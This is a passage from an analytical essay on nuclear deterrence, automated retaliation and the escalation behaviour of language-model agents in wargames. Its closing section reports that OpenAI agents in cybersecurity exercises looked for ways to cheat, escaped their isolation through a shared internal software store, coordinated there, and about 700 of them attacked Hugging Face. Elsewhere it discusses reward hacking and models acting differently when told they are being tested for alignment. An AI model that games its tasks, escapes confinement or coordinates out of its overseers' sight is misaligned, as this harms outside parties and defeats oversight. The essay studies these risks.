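The payoffs make the high rates less surprising. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes for the agents, with attacking alone as the best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and holding back alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent has a reason to hold back only if it expects later periods.

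The strength of that reason depends on numbers the agents didn't have. Suppose attacking alone is worth 4, each period of mutual restraint 3, mutual attack 1 and holding back alone 0. The game then has the structure of Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, with F = 4, W = 1 and S = 0. Under strategic risk, peace is possible if its long-run value, 3/(1 − δ), is greater than F + W − S = 5, where δ is the chance of another period. That chance has to be above 40%. If attacking alone were worth 100 instead of 4, it would have to be above 97%. Both sets of payoffs fit the ranking, so a model that attacked and a model that waited could each have been acting sensibly.

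When the agents knew the game would end after the tenth period, every game led to war, even between copies of Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the baseline. In the tenth period, the agents have no future to protect, so attacking is the better choice. If both expect an attack in the tenth period, they have nothing to protect in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period.

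One attack is enough to end the peace, so adding a third agent raises the risk of war even if no agent becomes more aggressive. The agents also became more aggressive, with 149 of 240 (62%) eventually attacking in the three-agent games, compared with 79 of 160 (49%) in the baseline.

Nearly all of the difference between games with and without messages appeared in the first period, when 51 of 80 baseline games ended, compared with 33 of 80 games with messages. This is odd because, according to Chupilkin's description, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods. If the program worked as described, knowing that they would be able to talk must have restrained the agents more than anything they read.

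Chupilkin's explanation is that messages helped agents build trust and agree on rules. For example, one copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise if both had complied. Such proposals may have helped some pairs stay at peace, but baseline pairs that survived the first period almost always stayed at peace too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has a better design for testing the effect of messages, because each agent receives a short message from the other before it chooses.

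None of Chupilkin's versions changed how bad a mutual attack was, so the experiment can't show whether deadlier weapons would have made the agents more careful. A researcher could test this by swapping the last two outcomes in the ranking, so that mutual attack became the worst outcome and the game became chicken. Backward reasoning from a known last period would then no longer lead inevitably to attack, and the 100% war rate should fall. If it stayed at 100%, the models would probably not be responding to the danger of mutual attack.

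### Eight nations and a narrator

Much of the expectation that AI players will escalate comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, eight copies of the same model led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback.

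All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The nations tended to build up their arms, which led to greater conflict and, in rare cases, nuclear strikes. Some models produced justifications for their choices based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

The agents decided how much to arm, and one that expected or wanted a war had reason to arm before attacking, so we can't conclude that the extra weapons made them more reckless. The statistical studies of nuclear states have the same problem. Rivera and colleagues' rules allowed only nations with nuclear capability to launch a nuclear strike, so a researcher could reuse their design and assign that capability at random.

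The five models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, though these are no longer current either. It also notes that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones in the original study.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and only the scenario that began without a conflict. They either changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, or added a short instruction to the prompt. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.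 The table gives the average escalation score per nation over 10 runs of each version.

| Version | Average score | Change from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Asked for a strategy balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
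| Asked for a strategy to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation had the largest effect. This worked much better than telling the model how wars escalate, which suggests that giving this model a reason to use such knowledge mattered more than supplying it. The request also resembles a new goal, so the result fits League and Dawson's suggestion that goals drive escalation. Every version still escalated to some extent over the 14 days.

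The evidence on nuclear strikes is weaker. The default version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six across all 10 games, and with the de-escalation request there were none. If most of those six came from one or two games, the difference could be due to chance. Such rare events also have a large effect on the average score because each nuclear action counts for so much.

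Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. The study also can't show how a restrained nation would fare among aggressive ones, since one model with the same settings played all eight nations. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 usually lost when it held back against opponents that didn't.

Another difficulty is that a language model helped decide what happened in these games. In Rivera and colleagues' design, fixed rules changed figures such as each nation's military capacity, but GPT-3.5 wrote the daily account of the consequences of the nations' actions. All eight players read this account before choosing again. If GPT-3.5 tended to describe small incidents as serious crises, the players could have escalated in response to its descriptions.

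Wargame designers face this problem with human referees, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on their adjudication methods to improve evaluations judged by an AI. The danger is greatest when the same model plays and judges. If it has learned that nuclear threats make opponents back down, it may make a threat as a player and then rule, as the judge, that the threat worked. The game would then seem to confirm a theory of deterrence that came entirely from the model.

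A judge could ruin a test of destructive capability in particular. If a researcher made the weapons ten times deadlier and the judge began describing every border clash in more frightening terms, the players might become more cautious without considering the weapons. Fixed rules for damage and territory avoid this problem. If free-form moves require a judge, it should at least not know which weapons the players have until someone uses them.

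### What models recommend on their own

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark asks models for single decisions, with no opponent or judge, in 151 scenarios, about half of which concern escalation in a crisis. The eight models tested rarely recommended nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats more often. Jensen and colleagues also put different nuclear-armed states into the same crises, but this does not necessarily show how the size of an arsenal affects a model's advice.

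On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Across all the countries, the rates did not consistently rise as arsenals got smaller, as one might expect if the models treated weak states as more desperate. North Korea has far fewer warheads than the United States, but the rate for France was close to that for Russia, which has many times more warheads than France. India had one of the lowest rates, although its arsenal is about the same size as Pakistan's.

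Doctrine seems to be a better explanation. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller set of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Naming a country also invokes its doctrine, history and reputation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its weapons. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says the benchmark can't determine whether such differences are legitimate or the result of bias.

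Jensen and colleagues also measured the effect of the sentences they added about the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. When the sentences mentioned a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. When they mentioned a tactical strike, only DeepSeek did. So there was no sign that mentioning the larger weapon made models more careful. But the sentences suggested an action without adding to the state's arsenal, so they tested how models respond to a suggestion more than how they respond to having a more destructive weapon.

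*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to separating the harm of a war from the chance of winning it. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five features of the war as either low or high. The models rated all 32 combinations, 10 times each, so the effect of each feature can be measured separately.

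The average rating was about 21. The table shows how far the average moved, in standard deviations of each model's ratings, when one feature changed from low to high. Chupilkin repeated the experiment with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and the average fell to about 7.

| Feature changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
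|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

These models respond to the harm of war when the chance of success stays the same, which the other experiments in this section cannot show. Without the extra sentence, the chance of success still mattered more than the harm for 17 of the 20 models. If deadlier weapons also made victory more likely, many models might become more willing to fight.

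It's less clear that the models were deterred. Deterrence depends on losses to one's own side, and the prompt didn't specify whose civilians would die. A model trying to avoid killing foreigners would give the same answers as one trying to protect its own people. The economic cost, which most readers would take to be the attacker's own, had the smallest effect. The labels "low" and "high" also can't show whether a model would treat a thousand deaths differently from a million.

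When the prompt included the extra sentence mentioning alignment, all 20 models became less willing to start a war, but they also gave less weight to military casualties and economic costs. An experimenter who used such a prompt could find models that were very peaceful and almost indifferent to a war's losses, and might wrongly conclude that deadlier weapons have no effect on their decisions.

### Comparisons with human players

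Comparing a model with people who faced the same choices can show whether the model is unusually aggressive. Payne describes earlier work in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behavior also depended on how the researchers framed the scenario, so the gap may differ in other crises.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students who had played four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choices would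 produce (17% to 33%).

Solopova and colleagues take the decline as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people, but a difference in procedure may be a simpler explanation. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas models given the published prompt must choose for both rounds in a single answer, without knowing what happened in the first. The researchers also don't report how often two groups of students would have agreed, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between people.

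The models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, to a moderate degree. About a third of the models' explanations were mainly about stability and de-escalation, but the researchers included deterrence in that category, so an explanation in it could still defend a threat. These results give no strong reason to think the models were much more reckless than the students. Because the weapons never changed, the results also can't show whether people and models would react differently to deadlier ones.

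### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the destructiveness of the weapons, the first-strike advantage and the players' goals separately. The formula from the first section shows why a researcher would have to vary all three. Ignoring the fixed cost, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth πV − (1 − π)D, where V is the prize, π the chance of disarming the opponent and D the damage if the strike fails. The table uses two values for each quantity, with a prize of 10 for a modest goal and 200 for an ambitious one.

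| Prize | Chance of disarming the opponent | Value of attacking, D = 100 | Value of attacking, D = 1,000 | Effect of deadlier weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | −45 | −495 | None: holds back either way |
| 10 | 95% | +4.5 | −40.5 | Stops attacking |
| 200 | 50% | +50 | −400 | Stops attacking |
| 200 | 95% | +185 | +140 | None: attacks either way |

An agent that weighs the damage will change its behaviour in only two of the four rows. A researcher who tested only the top row or only the bottom one would conclude that destructiveness doesn't matter. Averaging over the two prizes would make the first-strike advantage seem irrelevant to the effect of deadlier weapons, because they change the agent's choice for one of the two prizes at a 50% chance of disarming and for one at a 95% chance. Testing all eight combinations is the only way to show the interaction, meaning that the effect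 of one factor depends on the others.

This pattern takes more games to detect than a simple difference. Suppose deadlier weapons cut the attack rate by 30 percentage points in the two rows where they should matter and have no effect in the other two. An 80% chance of detecting the interaction would then require about 350 games, or 44 for each combination. If the cut were only 15 points, it would require about 1,400. These numbers are within reach, since Chupilkin ran 320 games and League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs for their follow-up.

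The researcher would also have to choose a scenario in which attacks are neither very rare nor almost certain. In Chupilkin's baseline, Claude Sonnet never attacked, so deadlier weapons couldn't have made it more restrained. GPT-5 fought in 95% of games, so deadlier weapons could hardly have made it more aggressive. A few dozen trial games with each model would help find a suitable scenario.

Researchers could start with scripted histories, which take less computation than full games. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the first nine rounds of the crisis are fixed and the model chooses only the tenth move, so the result can't depend on anything it did earlier. Researchers could use this method to change one number, such as the damage from retaliation, and see whether the final choice changes. They would still need to run full games between two agents afterward, because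 a scripted opponent can't act more fearfully or more cautiously as its own weapons get deadlier.

In those games, the rules should state how much damage each side's weapons would do and how likely they are to survive a surprise attack. The researcher could then vary the first-strike advantage by changing only the chance of survival. The agents shouldn't know when the game will end, since a known end was enough to cause war in all of Chupilkin's games. They should be able to make concessions and agreements, and the researcher should record these along with the attacks, because deadlier weapons might lead to fewer wars but harsher demands.

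The table above assumes a peaceful opponent, so it leaves out the preemptive motive. The researcher could help fill that gap by asking each agent every turn how likely it thinks an attack is. If attacks became more common at D = 1,000 and the agents also expected more attacks, fear would be a likely explanation. If their forecasts stayed the same, the researcher would have to look for another explanation, such as a reaction to the larger numbers in the prompt.

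A model might also ignore the weapons because it is repeating history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. A model given a recognizable Cold War crisis might likewise repeat the historical course of events whatever damage the weapons could do, so the scenario should be unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

As League and Dawson point out, running more games with one model makes the estimate for that model more precise but can't reveal its biases. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole experiment with models from several developers. They should also report each model's results separately, because an average of Claude Sonnet's 0% and GPT-5's 95% would describe neither model.

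## Automated retaliation and whether threats are believed

An agent whose weapons are certain to survive a surprise attack may still choose not to use them. Retaliating would be too late to prevent the attack and may only provoke a worse one. An attacker who expects this has little reason to believe a threat to retaliate.

Schelling's remedy was to give up the choice in advance. He borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could. A threatener tries to leave that chance to the opponent. Schelling also advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because an opponent who sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it.

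If the threat fails, both sides will wish they could cancel it, but the threatener has deliberately made that difficult. The two sides may also commit themselves at the same time. In one of Schelling's examples, two people bargain by letter, and each signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives. The offers are incompatible, so there is no sale. Two governments that handed their retaliation over to machines could end up in a similar position, with each relying on the other to prevent the conflict and neither able to.

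### The doomsday machine

Kahn took this idea to its extreme in 1960, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Attacking would then be suicidal, and no American leader would have to decide to retaliate.

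Kahn meant the machine as a caricature and rejected it as "not sufficiently controllable". According to a Hudson Institute paper, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four, but a coding error could set it off and nobody could stop it.

He also considered a version with a long list of acts that the Soviet Union must not commit. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

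A published rule also shows an opponent how far it can go without triggering retaliation. If five explosions trigger the machine, an attacker might try four. Schelling noted that someone facing a threat can proceed in small steps, none dramatic enough to bring the response. Lowering the trigger to one explosion would close that gap, but a single faulty reading could then set off the machine and end the world.

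The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer might have refused to launch, which made retaliation a little less certain, but might also have noticed a mistake.

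### What certainty costs

Schelling worked out when a threat that might fail is worth making. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the opponent complies, and the opponent gains 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment. Punishment costs each of them L. If r is the chance that punishment follows defiance, the opponent does better by complying when r is greater than 1/(1 + L).

The opponent may defy the threat anyway, perhaps because it never received the message or because the threatener misjudged what it wanted. If the chance of this is P, the threat is worth

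1 − P − P × r × L

to the threatener. The table assumes that P is 5%.

| Loss to each side from punishment (L) | Chance that punishment follows defiance (r) | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | −4.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −49.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 |

When the threatener can choose a small chance of punishment, deadlier weapons don't increase the expected loss from making the threat, as in the earlier brinkmanship example. A doomsday machine fixes r at 100%, so the threat is worth making only if P is below 1/(1 + L), or about 1 in 100 when L is 100 and 1 in 1,000 when L is 1,000. In Schelling's model, the same limit applies to the chance that the machine punishes an opponent who has complied, so an automatic threat has to be more reliable when the weapons are deadlier.

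Schelling imagined a "little black box" that has a small chance of starting a war each day until the opponent complies. The chance has to be small because the opponent needs time to comply. If that takes 10 days, a daily risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1%, and one of 5% to about 40%. Schelling thought that making the box more automatic might reduce the danger, since the opponent would have less reason to wait and see whether the box's owner gave in. But the owner sets the box's daily risk, whereas an early-warning system has some chance, which nobody sets, of mistaking something harmless for an attack.

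### What people said about an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Respondents read about a 2030 crisis in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

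The researchers first surveyed 800 members of the British public. They then removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because these might have exaggerated the effect, and surveyed about 1,060 more people. Finally, 117 members of the British parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table compares answers about the automated threat with answers about the human one.

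| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 11% under the human one. But more than 40% supported crossing it under either threat. Among the 117 MPs, the effect was equivalent to about 10 or 11 changing their minds.

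Automation made MPs more willing to concede, but oddly it didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the machine, and so more worried about the worst outcome, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from such an unprecedented threat. If voters were the reason, the machine gave MPs an excuse to concede, which would matter little to an AI agent with no voters to answer to.

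In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it didn't. Crossing the line therefore added no more risk under the automated threat than under the human one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may encourage people to back down. But someone who only wanted to avoid a nuclear attack had no new reason to concede, unless conceding would lead Russia to turn the machine off.

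In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation for an American first strike, from automation that a country might use to protect an invasion. They write that automated threats in their study were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, and warn that this could tempt states to build such systems. The results were more mixed than that summary suggests, given the MPs' answers about credibility and the second public survey's answers about backing down.

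Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the surveys are good evidence that a description of automation changes what people say they would do. They are weaker evidence about a real crisis, in which the target would first have to decide whether the machine existed and was switched on. If people had thought there was only a 50% chance that it was, the 12-point effect would probably have shrunk to about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could make the threat less effective. The surveys also can't show whether any leader would dare to activate the system, or how an AI agent would respond to it. Researchers could start to study AI agents' responses by giving language models the same two versions.

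Belief in a threat doesn't guarantee restraint either. In Payne's tournament, two copies of Claude that found each other credible escalated quickly.

### Programs that can read each other

An agent might be able to prove that a commitment is real by showing its opponent the code that will carry it out. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, also called open-source games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's code before acting.

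In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 5 for attacking alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both attack and 0 for holding back alone. Each player submits a program that can read the other's, and both programs hold back if the other is an exact copy and attack otherwise. Because the programs match, each player earns 3. If one player switches to a program that always attacks, the programs no longer match, so both attack and the switcher earns only 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Without readable programs, both players would attack.

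This is automated retaliation that the opponent can inspect in advance, but like the doomsday machine, it makes no allowance for mistakes. An extra space in one program would make both attack. With these payoffs, that would leave each player 2 points worse off. If mutual attack meant a loss of 1,000, the same typing error would be catastrophic. Researchers have proposed more flexible programs, including some that cooperate only if they can prove something about the other program's code.

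In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for 10 rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate when a strategy involved chance. Today's models would probably do better.

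However, the test leaves out the most important case for deterrence, which is how a program responds to betrayal. A program that always cooperates and one that retaliates against any betrayal behave identically towards a peaceful opponent, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing which programs would retaliate.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game, where taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent 2 points. There were 10 matches, and after each one the agents could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

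The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to agents that exploited them. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, although they could still read the code, the agents came to rely largely on what had happened in earlier matches, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simpler strategies resembling tit-for-tat. That kind of experience isn't available for a threat that someone can carry out only once.

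Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated evolution by letting the more successful types of agent multiply. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive. All of these agents could read each other's programs, so that ability didn't guarantee cooperation, and the results can't show how much it helped.

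### Why a trained network is harder to trust

A learned agent could give its opponent a complete copy of its network, but nobody can yet tell from the billions of numbers in a large network what it will do in every situation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also contrast inspectable code with opaque networks, and they cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by reward were transparent to each other but still didn't reach a cooperative equilibrium.

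The opponent could instead test the copy in simulated crises. Even if it responded correctly in all 3,000 simulations, its true error rate could be as high as 0.1%, which is roughly the limit for an automatic threat when L is 1,000. This estimate also assumes that the simulations resemble a real crisis and that the network behaves the same way in both. The second assumption would be risky for current models, since Chupilkin found that mentioning an alignment test made models less willing to start a war.

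Even after a network has been well tested, its developer may update it or run it with a different prompt. The opponent could check that the numbers in the network had not changed, but Jensen and colleagues found that an identical copy may act differently when its instructions change or when chance affects its output.

A designer could avoid some of these problems by putting the threat in a short program outside the network. The opponent could read the program, though it would still need proof that this program was in control. But a short program can identify an attack only by what its sensors report. A network might be better at recognizing a false alarm, but the opponent would have to trust a judgement it couldn't inspect. So making a threat easier to verify tends to sacrifice some of the judgement that could prevent a mistake.

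### When automation prevents more wars than it starts

Automation strengthens deterrence most when an attacker hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that this argument applies to countries without a secure second strike, and say it is stronger when faster and stealthier weapons leave leaders less time to decide. If the attacker already expects retaliation, automation adds little to deterrence.

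Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of a deliberate attack, and automating retaliation would cut that to 0.1%. Suppose also that sensors wrongly report an attack once every 20 years on average, and that officers recognize 99% of these reports as false. With the officers in charge, the yearly chance of war is about 0.55%. With an automatic response, it is about 5.1%. Automation would reduce the chance of war only if false reports came less often than about once every 250 years.

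Deadlier weapons could weaken the case for automation further. If fear of those weapons had already reduced the yearly chance of a deliberate attack to 0.1%, automation could remove at most that 0.1%, and one false report every 1,000 years would cancel the benefit.

In spring 2026, the US military made plans to act on an intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, that wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). An automatic response would have left them no time to find it. But keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee a real check, because people often trust a computer's conclusion too readily.

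Some governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law calling for a human role in nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems without the necessary safeguards.

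Automatic punishment is much easier to justify when the harm is small and reversible, as when one software agent cuts off another's access for an hour. In Schelling's example, a guaranteed loss of 1 is more than enough to make the opponent comply, and the threat is worth making as long as it fails less than half the time. If the loss is 1,000, the threat is worth making only if it fails no more than about once in 1,000 times.

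## Accidents, organizations and the agent break-ins of 2026

A nuclear state relies on a large organization to store its weapons, watch its radar screens and carry out its orders, and members of that organization can bring about a war that nobody in the government wants. Deterrence theorists usually treat the state as a single player that decides whether to attack. Two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, disagreed about how much this danger matters. Their debate is relevant to AI agents because developers now run them in large groups, which can go wrong in some of the same ways.

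Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons make states careful. He expected the weapons to spread slowly to more countries and suggested that this might be for the better. In his account, leaders can easily see how much damage a nuclear war would do, and even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter them, so the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". According to a summary of his claims by Arms Control Wonk (2009), he also thought that the fighting would probably de-escalate quickly if deterrence failed.

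In *More Will Be Worse*, revised from a 1994 article, Sagan replied that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real states will do. As quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he described the people in charge of the weapons as "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations". Even a government terrified of war needs its armed forces to build weapons that would survive a surprise attack and never to fire them by mistake. Sagan doubted that they would reliably do either.

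Routines can undermine a deterrent, as they did for Egypt's air force in 1967. Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel's fear of them discouraged war. But the Egyptians parked most of their planes wing-tip to wing-tip, and their dawn patrols always ended at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45 and destroyed nearly the whole force. Egypt had enough planes to retaliate after a surprise attack, but the way it parked them and the predictable timing of its patrols gave Israel a large first-strike advantage.

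### Why complex systems have accidents

An organizational accident is a disaster that arises from the ordinary workings of a complex organization without anyone in it intending one. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system that combines complex interaction with tight coupling. Interaction is complex when parts of the system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily understand. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, leaving little slack to catch a mistake. Nuclear forces have both features, since they link many sensors, commanders and launch crews and are designed to retaliate promptly. Irreversible automated retaliation would remove most of the remaining slack.

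Sagan added that people inside an organization want different things. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, officers at an air base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them immediately on their own. This broke the safety rules but made the missiles readier for war. When investigators later looked into it, someone altered the evidence to keep it from higher authorities.

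That also made it harder to learn from the incident. Firing someone is usually easier than changing a procedure, so leaders have a reason to blame junior staff for an accident, and junior staff have a reason not to report problems. Sagan found that the American military didn't change the relevant procedures after the incidents of 1962 and repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

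Safeguards can create new dangers. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders needed to know whether the Soviets had bombed it or its communications had failed, so they kept a bomber circling overhead to check. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons, and if a crash had set one off, the explosion would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

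### Near-misses that did not become wars

On 28 October 1962, the command responsible for North American air defence received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. The officers in the control room discovered this only after the expected explosion failed to happen.

Waltz wrote of nuclear forces that "all countries have so far been able to control them," and the near-misses did end without a war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that several American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Someone who agrees with Waltz can argue that fear of nuclear war makes people look for reasons to doubt an alarm, while someone who agrees with Sagan can reply that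 another officer might have believed this one.

The record can't settle this, for the same reason that 77 years without a nuclear war can't show that the yearly risk was small.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay from 1960, helps to connect the two positions. It argues that accidents don't cause war but can trigger decisions that do, so deterrence can also influence what happens after an accident. (In Payne's simulated crises, by contrast, a rule escalated some actions automatically, so no player could decide to stop the accident.)

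Suppose an officer must decide whether to launch after an alarm. If the attack is real, launching at once saves missiles worth 100 units to the officer's side. If the alarm is false, launching starts a war that does 1,000 units of harm. The officer should launch only if the chance that the attack is real is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. If deadlier weapons multiply both numbers by ten, the threshold stays at 91%. If they raise only the harm from a mistaken war, to 10,000, the threshold rises to 99%, as Waltz would expect. Protecting the missiles, so that launching at once saves only 10, also raises it to 99%, without making the weapons deadlier.

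This assumes that the officer knows how reliable the alarm is and has time to think. Most of Sagan's examples involve people who had neither that knowledge nor the time, or who followed a routine without making such a calculation.

### Many copies of one model

Groups of AI agents can meet both of Perrow's conditions. The agents read and build on each other's work, which makes their interactions hard to predict, and they can act within seconds. They may also all be copies of the same model, with the same faults.

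Shared faults limit how much extra reviewers can help. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If two reviewers make mistakes independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model, and half of each one's misses come from a fault they all share, adding more copies can never bring the miss rate below 1 in 200.

Another danger is what organization theorists call goal displacement, in which people focus on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of its purpose. Sagan describes a programmer at a Lithuanian nuclear power plant who reported a virus in the safety computers in 1992. Investigators concluded that the programmer had put it there to earn a bonus for improving safety. AI researchers call similar behaviour reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a passing score.

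An AI agent with permission to act on what it observes can also misread its surroundings, as people do. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, Saddam Hussein authorized officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. In the same war, someone saw a large explosion and announced over the radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". No nuclear weapon had been used, but an Iraqi officer who made a similar mistake about Baghdad could have launched a chemical or biological attack on Israel.

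### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a set of cybersecurity exercises. To pass an exercise, an agent had to break into a practice program using one particular flaw. The designers estimated that they had accidentally made 30% to 40% of the exercises impossible. Many of the agents given these impossible exercises started looking for ways to cheat.

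*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perrow's idea of complex interaction fits this well, since a tool for installing software had become a way for hundreds of agents to organize.

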